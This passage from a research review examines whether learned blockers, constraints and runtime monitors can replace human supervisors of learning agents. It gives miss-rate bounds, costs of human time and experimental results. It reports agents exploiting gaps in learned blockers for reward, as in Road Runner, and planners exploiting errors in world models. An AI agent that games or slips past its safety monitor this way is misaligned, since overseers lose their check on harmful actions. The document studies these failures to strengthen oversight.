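With $p = 0.01$, a $k$ of 99 already brings the miss rate to one half. In the example, $k$ is 5,000.

An agent will exploit a gap in a learned blocker only if it finds the gap and using it earns more reward. Both happened in Road Runner, where the agent found a rewarding way to die that the blocker missed. In Pong, the blocker left no such gap, and it kept working with every new agent that Saunders and colleagues tried.

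*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a related result for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. If the agent can choose from a rich enough class of policies, some exploitation of the model's errors is inevitable. The paper adds that small, rare errors in how the model ranks policies are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. But a missed danger may be large, and training can make it common even if it was rare in the log.

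### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh interventions as the agent's behaviour changes and retrain the constraint on them, but the supervisor then has to keep watching. If she watches a random 5% of episodes, an average of 19 dangers will get through before she first sees the agent use a new gap in the constraint. If she watches half of all episodes, the average falls to one, but she is still doing half of her original work. The agent may also find another gap after each retraining.

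An ensemble of learned constraints needs less human time. The designer trains several models on the same log and blocks an action if any of them flags it. Their errors are not independent, because they learned from the same log and may all be wrong where it has no examples. The ensemble can therefore miss far more than the one danger in ten billion that would get past five models if each missed 1% independently. False alarms also add up. If each of the five models wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions, independently of the others, the ensemble blocks 9.6% of them.

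*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) makes up for a log with few or no unsafe examples by generating unsafe futures to learn from. It generates them with an ensemble trained to predict how the world responds to actions. The paper's guarantee assumes that the true response always lies within the range of the ensemble's predictions. This assumption is hardest to justify in unfamiliar states, where an agent is also likely to find gaps.

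A cautious default gives the agent something safe to do when it is unsure. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent tracks its accumulated cost in each episode and switches to a conservative policy when necessary to stay within its budget. The paper proves that, with high probability, this keeps every training episode within the budget. However, the agent gets a lower return whenever the conservative policy is in control.

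The proof covers only the harm that the cost function measures. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes between hazards that the cost function omits and hazards that it includes but the model underestimates. Pessimistic estimates help with underestimated hazards but can't add missing ones. A cost function learned from interventions may have both problems.

### Four tasks that people completed without violations

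Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define inverse constrained reinforcement learning as using expert demonstrations to infer the unstated constraints the experts follow (*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) compare several such methods with their own, SafeQIL, which builds a cautious default into the agent's value estimates (*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*).

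SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability $D(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The reward for a step is then roughly

$$D(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-D(s)\big)\log D(s).$$

With a task reward of 1, a familiar state ($D = 0.9$) gives 0.89 and an unfamiliar state ($D = 0.1$) gives −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar state from the demonstrations, so that an unexplored shortcut does not look better than what the human did.

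The tests used four simulated tasks, each with 40 human demonstrations recorded with a keyboard. In Goal, a simple robot has to reach a target among obstacles, and in Circle it has to circle without crossing a boundary. In Button and Push, a car has to press buttons or push an object. The tests compared SafeQIL with other methods, including ICRL, from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which learns an explicit cost and trains a policy under it. VICRL instead estimates a probability distribution over constraints, and SAC-GAIL rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrations. SAC is an ordinary learning algorithm with no constraint.

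Each cell gives the average safety cost per episode, followed by the average reward.

| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 / 11.4 | 0 / 24.3 | 0 / 14.1 | 0 / 7.5 |
| SafeQIL | 34.2 / 5.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 57.2 / −0.6 |
| ICRL, its own best settings | 62.6 / 23.2 | 177.9 / 28.4 | 222.0 / 0.3 | 203.1 / 0.0 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | 42.8 / −0.5 | 34.1 / 8.2 | 145.9 / −15.8 | 178.8 / 1.2 |
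| VICRL | 63.0 / 21.9 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 55.8 / −9.1 |
| SAC-GAIL | 44.8 / 7.2 | 34.0 / 11.9 | 98.2 / 0.1 | 88.0 / 0.8 |
| SAC | 49.2 / 27.5 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 |

The human demonstrations had no violations, so perfect safety was possible in every task. Among the learned policies, only VICRL in Circle came close, with a low cost and a reward slightly above the human's. The only rule in Circle is a boundary. In Goal, the constraint VICRL inferred did not lower its cost below that of its underlying learning algorithm without a constraint (57.2).

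SafeQIL had lower costs than ICRL in all four tasks, but VICRL had lower costs than SafeQIL in three of them. Papadopoulos and Vouros prefer SafeQIL because VICRL's rewards collapsed in Button and Push. But SafeQIL's rewards were also negative in both tasks, and its cost in Button had a standard deviation of 73 over three training runs, which is larger than the average. In another test, on Goal, they removed the part of SafeQIL that ties its values to the demonstrations. The cost fell to 8.4 and the reward to −3.7, so the agent became safer mostly by no longer pursuing the task.

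The team also tuned each method's settings to improve the tradeoff between reward and true cost. A designer who doesn't know the constraint can't do this, so all the methods would probably do worse in practice. The tasks were also the same in training and testing, so the only shift was from the states a careful person visited to those a learning agent visits.

### A different agent

There is better evidence that a constraint can carry over to another agent, though all of it comes from simulations and games. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applied constraints learned with a four-legged robot to a simple point robot with a different reward, and to the original robot with two of its legs disabled. Both robots reached expert-level performance. Agents given constraints from two other methods earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint. Chirra and colleagues had similar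 success transferring constraints from a point robot to a four-legged one.

These rules were about the world, such as where a robot may go, and the paper compares them to a speed limit that applies to all vehicles. A rule learned from takeovers is often partly about the agent. No vehicle should touch the wall, but how early it must brake depends on its brakes. A rule to start braking by 3 m would fail for a truck that can brake at only 0.5 m/s², because it needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s. Qadri and colleagues found that an expert's safe driving reveals the states from which failure is unavoidable. Those states also depend on the brakes, so constraints learned from demonstrations have the same problem. A designer who knows the new agent's dynamics could keep only the failure set and recompute the safe set.

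### New tasks from mixtures of old ones

Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, learns a constraint that stays valid when the reward changes. It describes each demonstrator's policy $\pi$ by a list of features $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, such as the expected discounted amount of speeding. Each cost is assumed to be a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights $\phi_j$, so the expected total cost is $\phi_j \cdot \mathbf{f}(\pi)$. If two demonstrators both stay within the unknown budget $\xi_j$, then for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

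$$\phi_j\cdot\big(\lambda\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_2)\big) = \lambda\,\phi_j\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\phi_j\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi_2) \le \xi_j.$$

Any policy whose features are a mixture of the demonstrators' features is also within the budget. These mixtures form the convex hull of the demonstrators' features, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. The argument doesn't depend on the demonstrators' rewards, so the hull is valid for any new task.

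Suppose one safe driver speeds 18% of the time and tailgates 2% of the time, and another speeds 4% and tailgates 16%. A policy that speeds 11% and tailgates 9% is halfway between them and must be safe, even if it takes a route that neither driver took. A policy that speeds 3% and tailgates 1% is outside the convex hull of the two drivers' rates, and CoCoRL rejects it because the method does not assume that less tailgating is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe.

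The argument assumes that every demonstrator is safe, that someone has listed features that capture every hazard, and that each demonstrator's average behaviour is known. If the averages are estimated from recordings, the guarantee allows a small excess $\epsilon$ over each budget. For 200 demonstrators, four features, four constraints and $\gamma = 0.9$, the paper's formula requires about 19,400 runs from each demonstrator to keep $\epsilon$ at 0.1 with 95% confidence. Takeover logs don't fit the method directly, because the safe policy in them is the learner and the supervisor together.

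The first tests used 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could enter certain cells. CoCoRL stayed safe when the goals changed, and also when it learned in an environment where 20% of moves were random and then acted in one where none were. With more demonstrations, its return approached the best possible. Methods that turned the constraint into a reward penalty were unsafe throughout. Choosing the best demonstrated policy for each new goal worked as well as CoCoRL while the environment stayed the same, but was unsafe when it changed.

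In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right at an intersection and then had to drive straight across. In another test, it went from traffic with defensive drivers to traffic with aggressive ones. Every policy it found inside the hull was safe, and returns were high with about 200 demonstrations. When the search found no policy inside the hull, as sometimes happened, the team substituted a controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward. The penalty methods mostly avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars, and these violations were much more frequent on the new task.

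The CoCoRL work is the strongest evidence for transfer to new tasks, since it combines a proof with matching experiments. But computer programs generated all the demonstrations. In the driving tests, the team gave CoCoRL exactly the four features that the true constraints used, so it had to learn the limits but not which features mattered. "Safe" meant staying within those limits, one of which allowed collisions in up to 5% of time steps.

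*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) presents a method that relies less on a ready-made task description. The method splits what it learns from demonstrations into a reward for the task and a penalty that should also apply to other tasks. Its tests covered 6,000 simulated settings in which a robot carried trays, wiped surfaces or followed walls.

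### A different supervisor

Supervisors can follow the same rule with different margins, or follow different rules. If one person takes over at 3 m from the wall and another at 5 m, a classifier trained on both logs might place the boundary at 4 m, which matches neither. One rule with an adjustable margin could fit both people, but it would not be enough if one of them also intervened over slow driving.

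Even one person's demonstrations may not be consistent over time. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of their tests, Push and Goal, with up to eight times as many demonstrations, recorded over several days. In Push, SafeQIL's cost rose from 57.2 with 40 demonstrations to 100.1 with 160, and was 77.3 with 320. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions, which led to conflicting actions in similar states, but they did not test this explanation. The pattern in Goal is less clear than they suggest, because with 160 demonstrations SafeQIL's cost was unchanged and its reward had doubled.

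Guo and colleagues directly studied how people differ, using the 400 recordings of their 20 web-agent users. The users were aged 20 to 30 and chose half of the tasks themselves. They report 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human ones, although the paper's averages per task imply only about 500 human actions. The team grouped users by how often and how late they intervened, how much they did themselves, and whether they handed control back.

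| Group | How its members intervened |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely |
| Takeover | Rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often and fairly late, alternating with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively and earlier, then handed control back |

The team first fine-tuned general predictors on data from everyone except the hands-off group, which had no interventions. The paper reports accuracy gains of 61.4% and 63.4%, but these are percentage points over weak starting models. The larger model started at 23.9% because it predicted an intervention at 88% of the steps where none happened. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 85.3%, which is no better than always predicting no intervention. On a timing score from 0 to 1, the tuned model reached 0.303 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the untuned commercial models, reached 0.293, though newer models may do better.

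The team then trained the smaller model further on each group separately. For hands-on and collaborative users, the version trained on their own group best predicted when they would intervene, which suggests that a predictor loses accuracy when the style of supervision changes. For takeover users, the hands-on version did better than their own. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, because the takeover group had only 11 interventions in 131 steps. The test data for all three groups contained just 37 interventions, so a few lucky predictions could have changed the ranking.

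The study doesn't show how well a predictor works for a new person, because the team split the data by recording, which meant the same users could appear in both training and testing. Wang and Fitzgerald's forecasts did work for new people, but they predicted only when corrections would happen.

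## Whether a learned constraint can replace the supervisor

A learned constraint can replace the supervisor only if it catches nearly every danger. Somebody has to supply dangerous examples to train it and more to test it. If the agent rarely attempts anything dangerous, collecting both sets takes a great deal of human time.

### The cost of 120 catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time $C$ that a person must spend overseeing the agent before a blocker can take over. She has to process every observation, safe or not, so $C$ is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations:

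$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the supervisor's average time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs in its training data.

In Pong, where the rule to be learned was about the height of the paddle, $\rho$ was 166 for the new agent and $N_{\text{cat}}$ was 120. At 0.8 seconds per observation, labelling comes to 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours. After 200,000 frames, once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with an agent like that, collecting 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of labelling around the clock.

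Faster labelling helps only up to a point, because a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation. In a harder game such as Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could walk off, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all those frames would take at least a year.

A more data-efficient agent can increase the human's work because it stops attempting catastrophic actions sooner. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively and attempt many catastrophic actions early, while the human is there to block them.

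### Testing takes longer than training

Suppose the finished blocker misses a share $p$ of dangerous actions. The probability that it catches all of $n$ independent test cases is $(1-p)^n$. A perfect record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ above the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A perfect score on 120 new catastrophes would show only that the miss rate is below 2.5%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the blocker needs about 3,000 cases without a miss, or about 4,700 if it misses one. At Pong's rates, the human time comes to:

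| Purpose | New agent | Agent that avoids most catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 120 catastrophes for training | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| 3,000 catastrophes for testing | 111 hours | 7.6 years |

A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is not an especially strict standard. The trained Pong agent attempts a catastrophe every 100,000 observations, so at that miss rate one would get through every 100 million observations, about the length of a single long training run.

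The bound also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the blocker will encounter in use. Thirty frames from one approach to a wall are not independent, so they count as closer to one case than to thirty. An agent that seeks out catastrophes could supply 3,000 cases within a day, but the bound would cover only the kinds of danger this agent finds. If another agent keeps training while the blocker screens its actions, distribution shift can invalidate the bound, as the late failure in Road Runner showed.

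### Calling the human only when needed

To save the supervisor's time, the system could let her do something else until an alarm calls her back. Saunders and colleagues point out that the alarm then needs the reliability that the blocker lacked. For every new kind of catastrophe, the system must either block the action itself or make sure that she is watching. In environments where actions can be delayed, it could hold back any action that might lead to an unfamiliar situation until she has judged it.

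HG-DAgger's warning threshold, the average disagreement among its neural networks over the last quarter of takeovers, could serve as such an alarm. If $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the variances of the networks' outputs, such as steering and speed, Kelly and colleagues measure the disagreement, or "doubt", as

$$d = \sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots}$$

Earlier takeovers don't count towards the threshold, because they came from policies that drove less like the final one.

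For a policy trained on the real test car, this threshold separated free space from obstacles and off-road areas about as well as any other value. A slightly higher one marked dangerous areas as safe. But because the threshold is an average of the doubt at takeovers, an alarm based on it can miss many of them. If the doubts at four takeovers were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the threshold would be 0.4, and two of the takeovers would have happened without an alarm. Simulated cars that started below the threshold still had about one collision every 1.6 km, so low doubt did not guarantee safety either. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to assess the trained policy and left its use as a live switch to future work.

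The conformal calibration described earlier for danger scores would set the threshold lower. If the threshold is the lowest doubt recorded in 19 takeovers, the next takeover has at most a 5% chance of coming without an alarm, provided it comes from the same distribution as the others. With 999 takeovers, that chance falls to at most 1 in 1,000.

This uses fewer examples than 3,000 test cases, but its guarantee is weaker because it is an average over all the logs that someone might have collected. For the designer's one log, 999 takeovers give 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 3 in 1,000, which is the same $3/n$ bound. A low threshold also calls the supervisor more often, and if most takeovers were because of slowness, the guarantee mostly covers slowness too.

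### Monitors trained on takeovers

*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduced Sirius, a system that retrains a robot on corrections from a person who watches it work. The paper left automatic error detection, without constant supervision, to future work.

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) labelled the moments just before each human takeover as failures and trained a classifier to recognise them. While the robot works, a learned model generates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. The monitor calls the human if these futures tend to look like failures or unlike anything in the demonstrations. The classifier needs takeovers to learn from, so a person supervised the whole first round.

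By the third round, human and robot together succeeded in 83–100% of runs on four tasks, compared with 58–88% for ThriftyDAgger at a similar number of interventions. These rates don't show how many dangers the monitor missed, because they also depend on how well the human rescued the robot. A separate test compared the steps the monitor flagged with those marked by a person who watched everything. Both marked only 21–32% of the steps that either marked. If each marked the same number of steps, the monitor found between a third and a half of hers. This measure is harsh because it counts a slightly early alarm as a mistake, but it is the most direct evidence in the paper, and the result is poor. Each task also had only one human supervisor.

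Sirius-Fleet, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, covers many tasks and relaxes its alarm as the robot improves. If the robot controls a share $x$ of the steps itself, the monitor's test for unfamiliar states uses the percentile

$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2x}.$$

At $x = 0.2$ it flags roughly the 14% of states that are least familiar, and at $x = 0.9$ roughly 6%. (The paper prints the formula with the human's share in place of $x$, which would make the monitor more lenient as the robot got worse, the opposite of what the text describes.)

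This rule could reinforce its own mistakes. Once the human steps in only when called, every danger the monitor misses lowers her share of the driving, which makes the monitor less likely to call her. Combined success stayed above 95% over three rounds, so this effect evidently stayed limited in the experiments. Occasional rounds with full supervision would be a sensible check.

### Calibrating on successes

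Failures are scarce, so some monitors set their alarm threshold using successful runs. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares a robot's path so far with every demonstration and raises an alarm if the closest match is worse than in most successful runs. A threshold at the 95th percentile limits false alarms to about 5% of successful runs, but it could still miss any share of the failures.

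| Task | Failures missed | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug | 22% | 18% |
| Pouring marbles | 2% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure is an average accuracy of nearly 95% across four tasks. That is hard to reconcile with these numbers, because even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to only 93.7%. ARMADA's share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, ARMADA started from a higher share because people had to help reset the scene after a failure.

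A rival method with conformal thresholds raised far too many false alarms in the same tests. Yu and colleagues suspect that the runs were not independent draws from one distribution, because the robot's starting positions varied. But varied starts alone would not break that assumption if the calibration and test runs drew them in the same way, so the cause is still unknown. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids conformal methods for a firmer reason. It trains its failure predictor in simulation, where friction differs from real friction, so the calibration data would have come from the wrong distribution.

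Even a perfect alarm is useless if the human can't respond in time. ARMADA's robots queue their requests for the next free operator, which works for a robot arm that can wait but not for a car. In the earlier example, the alarm has to come 3 m from the wall if the supervisor is attentive and reacts in half a second, but 12 m from it if she is busy with something else and takes five seconds. Both Sirius monitoring papers acknowledge that their tests used slow manipulation tasks in which mistakes are easy to correct.

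### Two systems from 2026

*UniIntervene++* (October 2026) gives most of the supervisor's job to a learned scheduler. The scheduler chooses between the policy in training, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a program of hand-designed movements. At regular intervals, it leaves the policy without help for a period that grows longer after repeated successes and shorter after a safety failure.

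Across five tasks with a real robot arm, people controlled 0.77% of the steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL, and the average success rate rose from 84% to 90%. Automated and human interventions together still took up 56% of the steps, so programs did most of what people had done before.

A person also has to be present for longer than they control the robot. In the longest training run, in which the robot moved a ring, a human was in control for 0.30% of the 131 minutes, or about 24 seconds. But human takeover remained the safety override, mainly for unsafe states early in training, and someone has to be watching to use it. The paper reports neither the time spent watching nor a rate of missed dangers. The scheduler's reward includes task success and the cost of automated help but has no separate term for harm, so there is little reason to expect the scheduler to have learned a safety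 rule.

PlowPilot, the web agent that Guo and colleagues built to ask for help only when it predicts an intervention, runs as a browser extension. Its 36.8% higher ratings came from six questions on topics such as effort, control and speed. Only four of the 16 people who rated it had also used the original agent.

None of the six questions covered harmful mistakes, and the study doesn't report how much human time the extension saved. The best general predictor had missed 29 of 37 interventions in the offline test. If the deployed models did no better, the agent failed to prompt users in about four out of five cases where they would have stepped in. Users may not mind this when the agent is looking up a car's price. But some of the original participants had stopped the agent to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo, and an average rating doesn't show what happened when such mistakes were possible.

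### Switching off the filter after training

An agent that has learned the rule might not need a filter. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* using goal-conditioned learning, which trains one policy to reach many goals. The method they built on treats every path the agent takes as a correct demonstration of how to reach wherever it ended up. Their method adds negative feedback, so a path that misses its intended goal also counts as evidence against the actions in it.

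In one experiment, a simulated point had to travel between random places outside a circular danger zone, and the direct route often crossed the zone. During training, a program checked whether each proposed action was safe. Some versions replaced an unsafe action with the best safe one, and others held the point still. Some also taught the policy that an unsafe action never leads to the goal, and one version taught this without blocking any actions.

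The team then switched off all interventions and recorded 5,000 trips for each version. Almost all versions of the new method still reached their goals accurately and stayed out of the core of the zone. Older methods that learn only from relabelled successes also avoided the core better after training with safe replacements, but they reached their goals less accurately. They did worse if training had held the agent still. So what the agent learns from an intervention matters as much as whether the intervention works. In Wagener and colleagues' experiments, one version of the simulated cheetah had a perfect safety record in training but was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed.

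Zhang and colleagues state that their result is not a formal guarantee. The designers drew the zone themselves, so the training signal had none of the errors of a rule learned from people, and the zone did not move for the test. The 5,000 trips also came from only five training runs. Even if all five policies had been flawless, the share $p$ of training runs that produce an unsafe policy could be as high as 45% (the 95% confidence bound, from $(1-p)^5 = 0.05$). The policies had also stopped learning, and one that kept learning might forget the rule, as the Pong agent did.

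A safer way to find out whether an agent still needs its filter is to freeze the agent, leave the filter on to block violations, and count how often it intervenes. If it never intervenes in 3,000 independent approaches to danger, the agent attempts a violation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. The count omits any violations the filter can't detect. But there is little downside to keeping a filter that almost never acts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest running their agent under one.

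### What a missed danger would cost

Whether to retire the human depends mostly on what happens when the substitute fails. Suppose the agent attempts $h$ dangerous actions an hour, the substitute misses a share $m$ of them and the supervisor a share $m_s$, each miss costs $L$, and supervision costs $w$ an hour. Retiring her saves money if

$$h\,(m - m_s)\,L < w.$$

The table uses invented costs, with one dangerous attempt an hour, supervision at $30 an hour and a supervisor who misses nothing.

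| Harm | Cost | Highest acceptable miss rate | Test cases needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spilled sweets | $5 | Any | None |
| Damaged robot arm | $10,000 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| Fatal collision | $10 million | 0.0003% | 1,000,000 |

The supervisor costs more than all the spilled sweets she could prevent. For fatal collisions, a million test cases would take over four years of round-the-clock labelling, even at the rate of Pong's new agent. Weighing the supervisor's wage against the cost of accidents also treats a death as acceptable if the wage is high enough. Saunders and colleagues rule that out by defining a catastrophe as something unacceptable under any circumstances.

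The case for replacing the supervisor is strongest when harms are reversible. The robot that Liu and colleagues trained tightens a nut with a wrench, and when it predicts a failure, it lifts the wrench and tries again without human help. If each insertion succeeds 90% of the time, ten in a row succeed only 35% of the time. If the robot detects every failure and retries once, each insertion succeeds 99% of the time, and ten in a row succeed 90% of the time. But some harms are reversible only if a person is there to reverse them, as when one of ARMADA's robots tips over a cup of marbles and someone has to pick them up.

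A harm can also be small but permanent, like an email sent to the wrong person. The substitute can then refer decisions to a person often, because the email can be held until the person answers. A mistaken bank transfer may be large but recoverable for a day or two, so a daily review could replace live supervision.

The strongest argument for the substitute, even where harm is severe, is that human supervisors also make mistakes. In McPherson and colleagues' study, 43 of 440 interventions came too late for steering to prevent a collision. If the supervisor misses 1% of dangers, the substitute's acceptable miss rate in the damaged robot arm example rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. However, a blocker trained on her decisions tends to miss the same dangers she does, and if her decisions also label the test cases, those dangers will be labelled safe. Someone would have to check the labels against actual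 outcomes, which is easy with sweets and marbles but not with pedestrians.
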